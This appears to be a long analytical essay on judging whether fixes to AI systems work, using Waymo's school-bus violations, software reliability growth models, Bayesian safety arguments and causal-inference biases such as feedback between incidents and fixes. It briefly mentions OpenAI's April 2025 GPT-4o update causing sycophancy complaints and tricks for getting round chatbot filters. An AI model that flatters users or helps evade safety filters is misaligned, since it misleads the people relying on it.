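Without that number, nobody outside the company can check Waymo's claim that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 tickets, 24 of them to Waymo, or about a third of 1%. That is a good record only if Waymo's cars made up more than a third of 1% of the traffic that met stopped buses. The district's police compared Waymo with other ticketed owners, about 98% of whom did not get a second ticket in the first semester. This is unfair to Waymo, because most owners have one or two cars and Waymo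 has a fleet. The police have a better point that a driver who gets a ticket may become more careful, and they had expected a company's cars to improve at least as quickly.

### The wrong answer of 12 January

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent, one of the people who advise the cars in unclear situations, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

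Six vehicles passed the bus during that one stop, and people were driving five of them. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo had recalled its cars for a software fault that tended to make them move off again after stopping, based on their own mistaken judgement. In this incident, the car stopped and, because its software was uncertain, sent a question to a Waymo agent. A count of software faults would be misleading whether or not it included the incident. Including it would suggest that the November update had failed, when the part of the system that the update changed may have worked. If the incident were excluded as human error, it would disappear from Waymo's safety record, even though Waymo employs agents to answer such questions and chose to let a single answer override a car that had already stopped.

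NHTSA avoids this problem in its questions. It defines the system as everything on or off the vehicle that contributes to automated driving, and it asks how remote staff decide whether a car may proceed past a school bus. Under that definition the incident counts, and the rate after the fix is 0.09 a day. Under Waymo's narrower description of the fault it doesn't count, and the rate is 5 ÷ 64 = 0.08. One case changes the rate only slightly, but a developer could change it much more by having its cars request help more often. Remote agents would then make some of the errors the software would otherwise have made, and the software's record would improve even if just as many cars passed buses.

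### The regulator's majority

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified in its inquiry happened after 17 November 2025. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Two weeks earlier it had opened another into a software update for frozen rear-view cameras on Ford Maverick trucks, citing five owners' complaints and an undisclosed number of failures reported by Ford.

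The Austin record shows the opposite, with 19 violations before the remedy date and 7 after. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta between May 2025 and January 2026. Even if all nine came after that date, the two cities together would have 19 before and 16 after. So either NHTSA knows of later incidents that are not in these counts, or it left out some of Austin's early ones.

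Press coverage of the query added to the confusion about when the violations happened. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, said that most violations came after the remedy, then gave 19 for Austin and 6 for Atlanta. The 19 is the Austin district's total from November 2025, and all of those violations came before the remedy date.

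NHTSA's count could differ from the school districts' because it covers the whole country, including Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, where Waymo began driving in February 2026. It can also include events that Waymo's own monitoring found but no camera ticketed, and it counts passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm. The period after the fix is also much longer. By 6 November 2026 about 174 school days had passed since the fix, compared with 64 between the start of the 2025 school year and the fix. If the rate fell by 68% everywhere, incidents after the fix would number 0.32 × 174 ÷ 64 = 0.87 times those before. A fifth more driving near school buses per school day would then put most incidents after the fix.

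That argument has a weak point, because NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents going back three years, and any older ones would add to the "before" count. The published filing can't settle this. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked both Waymo's own count and the total as confidential, and listed only eight traffic citations from the Austin district. Eight is well below 26 and close to the seven that Austin recorded after the remedy date, but the filing doesn't explain the figure.

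Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If there were also no uncited violations, the cars improved again after the November update. At the earlier rate of 0.09 violations a day, Austin alone should have recorded nine or ten over the roughly 103 school days between 26 March and 6 November. Even at the bottom of that rate's 95% interval, 0.034 a day, the chance of none would be only about 3%. A later software release or better instructions to the remote agents could explain the absence of citations. So could a lapse in ticketing, since the statement doesn't cover passes that only Waymo's own monitoring detected.

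## Models that build repairs into the failure process

Before-and-after comparisons, such as the one for Waymo's school-bus fix, treat a repair as a single break in the record. During testing, programmers repair software after almost every failure, so they needed a method that allows for continual repairs. Since the 1970s they have used *reliability growth models*, which describe how each repair changes the hazard and estimate the current hazard from the dates of the failures. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (Sangeeta, Sharma and Bala, 2019) puts the number of such models at more than 300.

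### Three ways to model a repair

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first in 1972. Their model assumes that a program starts with an unknown number of faults, N, and that each fault causes failures at the same hazard, φ, independently of the others. When a fault causes a failure, the programmers remove it at once and add no new one. After n failures N − n faults remain, so the hazard is

φ(N − n).

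In the Jelinski–Moranda model, every repair lowers the hazard by the same amount, φ, until no faults remain. *Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski--Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) also lists the assumption that users are as likely to run into each fault as testers were. The coding agent whose hazard falls by a fifth at every incident follows a variant called the geometric model, in which each repair removes a fixed share of the hazard rather than a fixed amount.

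The Goel-Okumoto model expects

a(1 − e^(−bt))

failures by time t, where a is the number expected in the long run and b is the rate at which faults come to light. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) shows, the average curve in the Jelinski-Moranda model has the same shape, with N in place of a and φ in place of b. The two models differ in what lowers the hazard. In Jelinski-Moranda it drops at each repair and stays level in between. In Goel-Okumoto it declines smoothly with time, whether or not anything has failed, and the failure counts follow a Poisson distribution. Jelinski-Moranda counts vary less than that, as the coding agent's do.

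Repairs sometimes fail or create new faults. Sangeeta and colleagues build on a model by Mahapatra and Roy in which each repair removes the fault with probability p, leaves it in place with probability q, and adds another with probability r. In the simplest case, the hazard after n failures is φ(N − n(p − r)), where N is the initial number of faults and φ is the hazard each fault contributes. If p is 0.8 and both q and r are 0.1, each repair reduces the number of faults by 0.7 on average.

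This formula can be rearranged as φ(p − r) × (N/(p − r) − n), which is the Jelinski-Moranda hazard with different parameter values. For example, a program with 11 faults and perfect repairs has the same hazard at every stage as one with 8 faults that are each more dangerous and repairs that remove 0.73 of a fault on average. Under this model, the dates of the failures can show how fast the hazard is falling but not how well the repairs work.

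### Fitting a short series

Suppose a customer-service chatbot gets the same amount of use every week and has eight incidents in 28 weeks. The waits before the incidents are 2, 3, 1, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 6 weeks, and the developer makes a repair after each incident.

Fitting the Jelinski-Moranda model starts with a guess for N, such as 11. The first wait then has 11 faults present for 2 weeks, which makes 22 fault-weeks. The next has 10 faults present for 3 weeks, and so on down to 4 faults for 6 weeks. The total is 188 fault-weeks, so eight incidents give a φ of 0.043 a week. Repeating this for other values of N shows that 11 makes the observed waits most probable, so 11 is the estimate. With N = 11, three faults remain, and the current hazard is 3 × 0.043 = 0.13 incidents a week, down from 0.47 at launch.

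| Model fitted to the eight dates | Faults at launch | Current hazard (per week) |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | 11 | 0.13 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 23 | 0.23 |
| Constant hazard, no improvement | not applicable | 0.29 |

The Goel-Okumoto model gives a current hazard almost twice as high, and eight dates are too few to show which model is right, or even to rule out that the repairs did nothing. Berchenko (2026), in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size*, describes how to calculate a range for N from the likelihood, and for this series the approximate 95% range is 8 to infinity. If N is 8, the chatbot has no faults left and will never have another incident. If N is infinite, each repair removes a negligible share of the faults, so the hazard is still 0.29.

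### When the number of faults can't be estimated

The best estimate of N, the number of faults, is sometimes infinite. The test is to number the waits from 0 to 7 and average those numbers, weighting each by the length of its wait. If the average is 3.5 or less, the waits show no tendency to lengthen and the estimate is infinite. Here the average is 4.3, so the estimate is finite (11 faults). Swapping the shortest wait (1 week) with the longest (6 weeks) would lower the average to 3.4 and make the estimate infinite.

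When the hazard is constant, the estimated number of faults is infinite exactly half the time, however many failures there are. This is because any order of the waits between failures is as likely as its reverse, and reversing the order moves the average to the other side of the midpoint. The other half of the time, the model estimates a finite number of faults and a falling hazard, even though the system isn't improving.

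Berchenko proves that failure data from a program with N faults contain no real information that N is finite until on the order of N^(2/3) failures have occurred. For a program with 1,000 faults, that is about 100 failures, and even then the estimate of N is infinite about 40% of the time. For a program with a million faults, it is about 10,000 failures. Estimating N for a chatbot that can go wrong in a very large number of ways would take far more incidents than any public database is likely to hold on it.

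### Use, new faults and missing reports

A fall in use can look like the effect of repairs. If people used the customer-service chatbot half as much after its fifth incident, the last three waits, measured in weeks of full use, are 2.5, 2 and 3 instead of 5, 4 and 6. The best estimate of N rises from 11 to 43, and the current hazard is 0.35 per week of full use, 19% below its level at launch. Without the usage figures, the estimated fall was 73%.

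Berchenko shows that detecting the effect of repairs takes more failures if the analyst must also estimate an unknown drift in use from the failures themselves. A steady drift can imitate the first effect of the repairs exactly, which leaves only a fainter second effect to detect. The number of failures needed then rises to the order of N^(4/5) for N faults, or about 250 for 1,000 faults. Recording the hours of use directly avoids this increase. Growth in use can hide the effect of repairs. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the raw number of incidents drifted up while incidents per million miles in California drifted down, though neither trend was statistically significant.

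Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto also assume a finite stock of faults. Most growth models do, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which considers eight of them for forecasting outages of machine-learning services. But AI developers keep releasing new versions, which can add faults. Suppose that updates add two faults a month on average, and that every fault causes one incident before the developer removes it. In the long run, the developer removes faults at the same rate as updates add them, so there are two incidents a month, whether each fault takes a week or a year to cause its incident. A finite-fault model fitted to the early months, when the developer was working through the original faults, would wrongly predict that incidents fall to zero.

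Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, list other ways in which modern software breaks the models' assumptions. Programmers don't repair faults immediately, their repairs introduce new ones, and anyone can report a bug. Mičko and colleagues still fitted nine models to 383,788 defects in 88 open-source projects and found that most could follow the cumulative number of defects closely. This is limited evidence for the models, because a cumulative count can only rise and many smooth curves will fit it. Earlier studies disagreed about which model was best, and one found that a model that fitted past defects well was the worst at predicting new ones.

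Incomplete reporting also distorts these models' estimates. Suppose a random 5% of incidents are on record. If the developer sees every incident and repairs every fault, the record looks like that of a program with 5% as many faults. If the developer repairs only the faults behind recorded incidents, the record looks like that of a program with the right number of faults, each 5% as hazardous as it really is. The estimated hazard is about a twentieth of the true one in both cases, but the estimated number of remaining faults is about 20 times too low in the first case and roughly right in the second.

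### Waymo's disengagements

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report *disengagements*, when control passes from the car to its safety driver. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted eight growth models to Waymo's 528 disengagements over 51 months. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers assigned each disengagement a random time within its month and repeated this to see whether the choice of times affected the results.

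After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one, which the car has an even chance of exceeding. The predictions differed widely. Those from the Goel-Okumoto model were more optimistic than the others, while those from the Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall models were more pessimistic.

Zhao and colleagues then checked how well calibrated each model's past predictions were. When a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance of a disengagement within some distance, one should happen within that distance about 30% of the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and one by Musa and Okumoto did best. The researchers then *recalibrated* the models, correcting new predictions by the size of past errors. For example, if disengagements had happened 45% of the time when a model gave a 30% chance, its new 30% predictions were changed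 to 45%.

After recalibration, most of the models roughly agreed. Goel-Okumoto still predicted longer distances between disengagements, and after the 400th disengagement it was less accurate than the four models that agreed. Those four predicted a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

That estimate is now out of date. With a constant hazard the median is 69% of the average, so it corresponds to an average of roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles per disengagement. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 628,839 miles in California in 2020 with 21 disengagements, or one every 29,945 miles, which means the disengagement rate had fallen by about two-thirds.

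Zhao and colleagues warned against using growth models to decide whether a car is safe. That decision depends on how the car will perform after its latest update, which the models predict from how earlier updates turned out. If the latest update makes the car much worse, the prediction doesn't change until the next failure, which comes earlier than predicted. After Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, its cars began driving past stopped school buses.

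The disengagement rate is also a poor measure of danger. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to and sometimes miss a hazard. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements could fall partly because they are missing more hazards.

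Later work has focused on the same California reports. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) added more flexible curves and a model that lets some cars be more failure-prone than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reanalysed the reports for December 2017 to November 2019 with a simpler model, in which disengagements per mile change by a constant percentage each month. The rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, and was flat at Zoox.

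Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts had twice the variance expected from a Poisson process. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. They suggest that the extra variation could come from changes in the routes or fleet, or from months with clusters of disengagements. Any steadying effect of the repairs was too small to detect.

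For AI agents such as coding assistants, Pan and colleagues found no long-running public record that includes both failures and exposure. They recommend that developers log every failure with the system's version and the hours or tool calls leading up to it, and record each retraining or policy change as a dated repair. They would treat changes a system makes to itself the same way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

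Growth models need many failures, but a self-driving car that is anywhere near safe enough will have very few fatal crashes, so the evidence for its safety is mainly miles driven without a death. Bayesian inference can combine these miles with other evidence. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible hazard rate, and updates it with the test results. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, which analysts often choose because it makes the mathematics easy.

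*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs that the analyst can justify. Of the many priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If those beliefs are sound, the correct full prior would give at least as much confidence.

In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues use a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for human drivers. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before road testing begins that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has simple backup systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

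The worst prior that fits this belief has only two possibilities. It gives a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver, the smallest improvement the belief allows. The other 10% is for a car only just more dangerous than a human, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect by driving it.

The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, a 95% probability. Over 69 million miles, the car has a 47% chance of causing no deaths if it is unsafe and a 99% chance if it is safe. A record without deaths is therefore 2.1 times as likely if the car is safe, which raises the odds to the required level (9 × 2.1 ≈ 19). The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had calculated that 275 million miles were needed, using a conventional method without prior beliefs.

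The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior belief. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident that the car is 100 times safer, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor's prior beliefs give no reason to expect it. Deaths greatly increase the miles the method requires. In an example with one death and a stricter target, it requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion for a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

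### Carrying evidence across a change

When a developer updates a car, discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful, but counting them in full assumes that the update did no harm. In 2020, Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the method to cases between these extremes. The assessor states a probability c that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method finds the worst joint prior for the two versions.

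In the example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. The target is again 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (c) | Further miles without a death that the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

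At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. This is because the worst prior gives a 70% chance that both versions are 100 times safer than a human, a 10% chance that both are slightly more dangerous than a human, and a 20% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly more dangerous than a human. As the old version drives more miles without a death, it becomes less likely that both versions are dangerous, but more likely that the old one is almost perfect. Beyond a certain point, a better record for the old version therefore means the new one needs more testing.

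Starting again without the old record would take only 69 million miles if the assessor were already 90% confident that the new version is 100 times safer than a human. In the 2020 example, the assessor has no such confidence and knows only how the new version probably compares with the old one.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that stays the same while the season changes. It measures safety as the probability of failure in a driving scenario, and the claim is that this probability is at most 1 in 1,000 in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

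With 200 summer scenarios completed without failure and no winter evidence, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises this minimum to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. Unlike the 2020 example, this one includes a direct belief about safety after the change, which helps the old evidence add confidence.

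These results depend on the assessor knowing what kind of failure each record describes. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene in a dangerous situation. The software can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but logs may show only that it failed. They found that filling in the type of failure in a way that seems cautious can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

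Neither method for carrying evidence across a change covers a repair prompted by an incident. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The 2020 method covers new versions but assumes that the old version had no failures of the kind under study, so it does not apply to a repair made after a fatal crash. The developer can still use the one-version method on the new version's own miles, if there is evidence for a prior belief about its safety that does not rest on the failed version's record.

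## Comparing systems that each respond to their own incidents

With records from many companies, an analyst can check whether products that got a fix have fewer incidents than products that didn't, usually with a regression that holds other recorded differences constant. If developers mostly fix the products that cause the most trouble, the regression can make a working fix look harmful.

### How a working fix comes to look harmful

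Suppose 50 risky chatbots have 5 incidents a month each and 50 safe ones have 1, with equal use. The developers of the risky chatbots ship a fix that halves the hazard, and the other developers do nothing. The fixed chatbots now have 2.5 incidents a month each, and the others still have 1. A regression of incidents on fixes would estimate that the fix adds 1.5 incidents a month per chatbot, when it actually prevents 2.5. The fixed chatbots would look safer than the others only if the fix removed more than 80% of the hazard.

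The same reversal appears in medicine. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied 2,178 men with HIV. Men taking zidovudine, an early antiretroviral drug, died at 3.6 times the rate of men who weren't. Men with low immune cell counts were more likely both to start the drug and to die. Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study lowered the ratio to 2.3, so the drug still looked dangerous.

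An analyst who knew which chatbots were risky would want to compare risky chatbots that got the fix with risky ones that didn't. In this example every risky chatbot got the fix, so the analyst cannot determine its effect from the records.

### The thermostat problem

Economists call an extreme version of this difficulty the thermostat problem. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, praised how America's central bank performed after the mid-1980s by comparing it to a thermostat that holds a room at a steady temperature while the weather changes. The economics blogger Nick Rowe, quoted in The American Prospect, later illustrated the statistical problem with a passenger who knows nothing about cars and watches a skilled driver hold a constant speed over hills. The pedal and the road both go up and down but the speed never changes, so the passenger wrongly concludes that neither the pedal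 nor the hills affect the speed.

Three hypothetical chatbots show how this could happen with AI. Without safeguards, they would have 2, 5 and 10 incidents a month.

| Incidents a month without safeguards | Share that full control removes | Incidents left | Share that partial control removes | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 1 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 80% | 2.0 |

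If developers adjust safeguards enough to fully offset differences in underlying danger, every chatbot has one incident a month, and incidents correlate with neither the safeguards nor the danger. If the adjustments offset only part of those differences, the chatbots with the strongest safeguards have the most incidents. Similarly, if Rowe's driver presses the pedal on a hill but not far enough to maintain speed, the car is slower when the pedal is pressed further.

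Adding the underlying danger to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because safeguards rise in step with danger. Equally dangerous chatbots have the same safeguards, so the regression cannot separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of danger. It could do so only if some developers chose stronger or weaker safeguards for reasons unrelated to danger, such as their budgets.

*When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) suggests spotting such a system by looking for a disturbance that should have an effect but doesn't, and then for something else that pushes in the opposite direction. If attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice double while incidents stay flat, a rise in the number of requests its filter blocks would suggest that the filter is offsetting the extra attempts. An outsider who sees only the incidents would see no change to investigate.

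### Giving each product its own baseline

A common remedy is to give each product its own baseline, called a *fixed effect*, so that the regression compares each product with itself at other times. This works in the opening example, where each risky chatbot falls from 5 incidents to 2.5 and each safe one stays at 1, so the estimate is correct at 2.5 incidents prevented. As in the self-controlled case series, stable differences between products cancel out, even if they are unmeasured.

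Fixed-effects regressions assume *strict exogeneity*, meaning that the chance part of a month's incidents is unrelated to fixes in any month, past or future. This assumption fails when developers react to recent incidents, because a bad month can lead to a later fix. *Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2025) distinguishes it from *sequential exogeneity*, which requires only that the chance part be unrelated to current and past fixes. When developers respond to incidents, the data satisfy at most this weaker assumption.

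Suppose a large number of chatbots all have a constant hazard of 1 incident a month, and any chatbot with three or more incidents in the first month gets a fix that does nothing. As in the single-product example, those chatbots average 3.29 incidents in the first month and the others 0.80, and both groups average 1 in the second. The fixed group falls by 2.29 and the unfixed group rises by 0.20, so the fix appears to prevent 2.49 incidents a month, even though the chatbots average only 1 a month without it. The error is larger than it would be without the comparison group. Including more chatbots would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

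Longer records shrink the false effect. Suppose that developers limit a chatbot's use for a month after every month with three or more incidents, and that the limit doesn't change the incident rate. The fixed effect compares each limited month with the chatbot's own average, which usually includes the bad month that led to the limit. That bad month counts for less in the average as the record grows. In this example, the false effect is exactly 2.49 divided by the number of months on record.

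| Months of records per chatbot | Incidents a month that the useless limit appears to prevent |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.04 |

With a year of records, the limit appears to prevent about a fifth of incidents. Bonhomme shows that the bias generally falls by about half when the number of periods doubles. Few AI products keep the same design for five years.

Controlling for the previous month's incidents causes a related bias, which the economist Stephen Nickell worked out in 1981. If each incident above a product's average leads to half an extra incident the next month, a year of data gives an estimate of about 0.5 − 1.5 ÷ 12 = 0.375. Leaving the previous month out can be worse. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (Klosin, 2024) found in simulations that when past outcomes affect current ones, omitting them biased the estimated treatment effect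 more than including them did, even when the treatment was random.

Analysts often defend these comparisons by checking that the two groups had parallel trends before the treatment. Bonhomme explains why groups can pass this check when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the chatbots with a hazard of 1 get a useless fix if they have five or more incidents over two months. Those that get the fix average 2.71 incidents in each of those months and the others average 0.90, so both trends are flat. In the third month both groups average 1, so the fix appears to prevent 1.81 incidents per chatbot. The check misses this bias because it only detects changes in the gap between the groups, and the bias comes from the gap's size. Bonhomme also cites a reanalysis of a job-training programme in which the groups passed the check but the estimates were still far from the result of a randomised experiment.

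Economists have methods that need only sequential exogeneity. The best known, by Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond, uses month-to-month changes and predicts each change in treatment from the product's earlier history, which later bad luck cannot have influenced. Its estimates can be unstable. One treatment variable over 12 months gives 66 possible predictors, many of them weak, and Klosin found that the choice among them reversed the sign of estimates in a study of temperature and economic growth. The method also can't evaluate a permanent fix in the two- and three-month examples above, because no product had a fix in the earlier months, so the history predicts nothing.

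Another difficulty is that incidents are counts, while the standard formulas are for linear models. According to *Moment Restrictions for Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Feedback* (Bonhomme, Dano and Graham, 2025), the vast majority of methods for nonlinear models also assume strict exogeneity, often implicitly. Solutions exist for Poisson regression, the usual model for counts.

Imai and Kim (2016), in *When Should We Use Linear Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, describe a trade-off. Fixed effects models account for unmeasured differences between products but assume that incidents don't lead to fixes. Other methods allow for that feedback, but only if the analyst has measured every important difference between the products.

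### Weighting by the chance of a fix

An early fix changes how many incidents a product has, and those incidents influence whether its developer ships another fix. Medical statisticians call this *treatment-confounder feedback*, where a *confounder* is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Recent incidents are a confounder for the second fix, but they are also part of how the first fix affects later incidents. Ignoring them makes the second fix look worse than it is, while holding them constant hides some of the first fix's benefit. Rytgaard and van der Laan note that statisticians who study repeated events warn against controlling for the number of past events.

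The biostatistician James Robins developed methods for this problem from the 1980s on. One of them gives more weight to cases whose treatment was unusual, given their history. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced the models that use these weights.

Suppose 800 chatbots launch at the same time. Half have an early fix, which their developers chose without regard to risk. Each chatbot's first month is either calm or bad. A bad month might happen because a method for getting round the chatbot's filters is spreading online. After a bad month 90% of developers ship a late fix, and after a calm month 10% do.

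| Early fix | First month | Late fix | Chatbots | Average incidents in second month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Bad | No | 30 | 12 |
| No | Bad | Yes | 270 | 6 |
| No | Calm | No | 90 | 4 |
| No | Calm | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Yes | Bad | No | 10 | 12 |
| Yes | Bad | Yes | 90 | 6 |
| Yes | Calm | No | 270 | 4 |
| Yes | Calm | Yes | 30 | 2 |

The late fix halves second-month incidents, whether or not the first month was bad. The early fix reduces the share of chatbots that have a bad first month from 300 in 400 to 100 in 400. With neither fix, the average chatbot would have 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 incidents in the second month. With both, it would have 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. Together, the two fixes therefore prevent 70% of second-month incidents.

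The 120 chatbots that got neither fix average 6 incidents, and the 120 that got both average 5. The averages are this close because most chatbots in the first group had a calm first month and most in the second had a bad one. Comparing the two groups directly suggests that the fixes prevent only 17% of incidents. Comparing chatbots with the same kind of first month gives 50%, which is the effect of the late fix alone.

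Weighting gives the right answer. Each chatbot's weight is 1 divided by the chance that its developer would make the late decision it made. After a bad month, 10% of developers shipped no late fix, so each of the 30 chatbots in the first row has a weight of 10, for a total of 300. The 90 in the third row have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 each, for a total of 100. The weighted average for these chatbots is (300 × 12 + 100 × 4) ÷ 400 = 10. The same calculation for chatbots with both fixes gives (100 × 6 + 300 × 2) ÷ 400 = 3. The early decision needs no weight because it was equally likely for every chatbot.

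Ordinary methods can err in either direction. Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, give a hypothetical HIV example in which treatment raises the count of immune cells by 50. A direct comparison estimates the increase at 60.9, and adjusting for the amount of virus in the patient's blood gives 42.6. In the zidovudine study, Hernán and colleagues used weights based on the men's changing blood counts and symptoms, which lowered the death rate ratio from 2.3 to 0.7 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.0). A drug that had seemed to more than double the death rate now seemed to reduce it.

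The method depends on *sequential ignorability*. Among products with the same recorded history, a developer's decision to ship a fix must be unrelated to how many incidents each product would later have with or without the fix. The data can't confirm this. If the analyst of the 800 chatbots had no record of which ones had a bad first month, the weights would all be equal and the estimate would return to 17%. Developers of real products see private logs, internal test results and unpublished complaints, so an outsider's weights would probably miss much of what drove their decisions.

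The method also requires that, for each incident history, some products get the fix and some don't. The 30 chatbots in the first row count as 300 of the 400 in their weighted average. If 99% of developers responded to a bad month, only 3 chatbots would be left in that row, each counting as 100. If all of them responded, the method couldn't estimate the number of incidents without a fix. This is the case for the risky chatbots in the opening example.

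Researchers applying the method to AI would need a monthly record for each product of what its safety team knew at the time, including incidents, near misses, usage, test results and pressure from regulators or the press. They would also need to know what the team shipped and when, and in which months it considered a fix and decided against it. Hernán and colleagues had 143,194 person-months of data, with an examination and blood samples every six months. Public AI databases record a small share of incidents and almost no decisions against a fix.

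### Fixes whose timing doesn't depend on incidents

Without such records, an analyst can look for fixes that would have come when they did whatever the recent incidents.

A fixed release schedule can reduce this bias. If a developer ships an update on the first of every month, chance clusters of incidents are as likely to come after a release as before it. A useless update will then appear to do nothing on average, whereas a useless update released only after a month with three or more incidents will appear to cut them by 70%. But developers may put more safety work into the scheduled release that follows a bad month, so comparing releases with many safety changes to releases with few brings the bias back. Developers may also postpone a release after an incident, in which case the analyst should use the planned date.

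OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly meets the condition. Complaints about sycophancy can't have determined the release date, so their rise from 25 April is reasonable evidence of what the new version did. But the complaints prompted the rollback, so comparing complaints before and after it gives weaker evidence of the update's effect.

Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 also appears unrelated to earlier school-bus violations. However, Austin's school year had begun the day before, so there was hardly any term time with the old software to compare against. An analyst would need violations from the previous school year, when the fleet and its routes were different.

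A staged rollout gives some users or vehicles the fix before others, so an analyst can compare the two groups over the same days. Even if a cluster of incidents prompted the fix, this comparison is unbiased as long as the order of the rollout is unrelated to who had the incidents. A company that starts with the customers who complained most would recreate the bias in the two-month example, in which a useless fix seemed to prevent 2.49 incidents a month. Updating customers in alphabetical order would avoid this.

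Austin recorded five violations while Waymo was rolling out its November update. Suppose that half the driving in those days was on the new software and that Waymo chose the order of updates without regard to location. If all five cars had the old software, the update would look effective, but an update with no effect would produce that result one time in 32 (0.5⁵). A four-to-one split would be very weak evidence. Character.AI's restrictions on minors don't allow a similar comparison among minors. The company tightened them in steps, but each step applied to all under-18s at once, leaving only adults for comparison.

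Outside events can also force a change on many products. For example, a supplier may retire a model that hundreds of businesses use, or a new law may require age checks. One business's bad month seems unlikely to prompt either. But Bonhomme warns that this argument often fails, because governments respond to average outcomes even when they ignore individual ones.

Suppose 100 businesses use the same model, each with 1 incident a month on average, and the supplier replaces the model after any month with 115 or more incidents in total. This happens in about 8% of months, and those months average about 119 incidents, or 1.19 per business. A useless replacement would therefore appear to cut incidents by 16%. This is much less than the 70% when each business reacts to its own count, because most of the bad luck averages out across the businesses. It averages out only if the businesses' bad months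 are independent. If a new trick for getting round the filters affects all of them at once and then fades, the total rises and falls with it, and a useless replacement appears to work however many businesses there are.

Many outside changes to AI products fail the test because they are themselves responses to incidents. RubyGems suspended new accounts because of a flood of malicious packages, so a later fall in malicious packages is weak evidence that the suspension worked. Age-check laws that follow lawsuits over teenagers' deaths raise the same doubt, even for companies that nobody has sued. A copyright ruling that forced a company to retrain its model would be a better case because it would be unrelated to the model's safety record. But retraining changes many things at once, so a later fall in incidents could be credited only to the new model as a whole, not to any particular safeguard.

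## What trends in public incident databases can support

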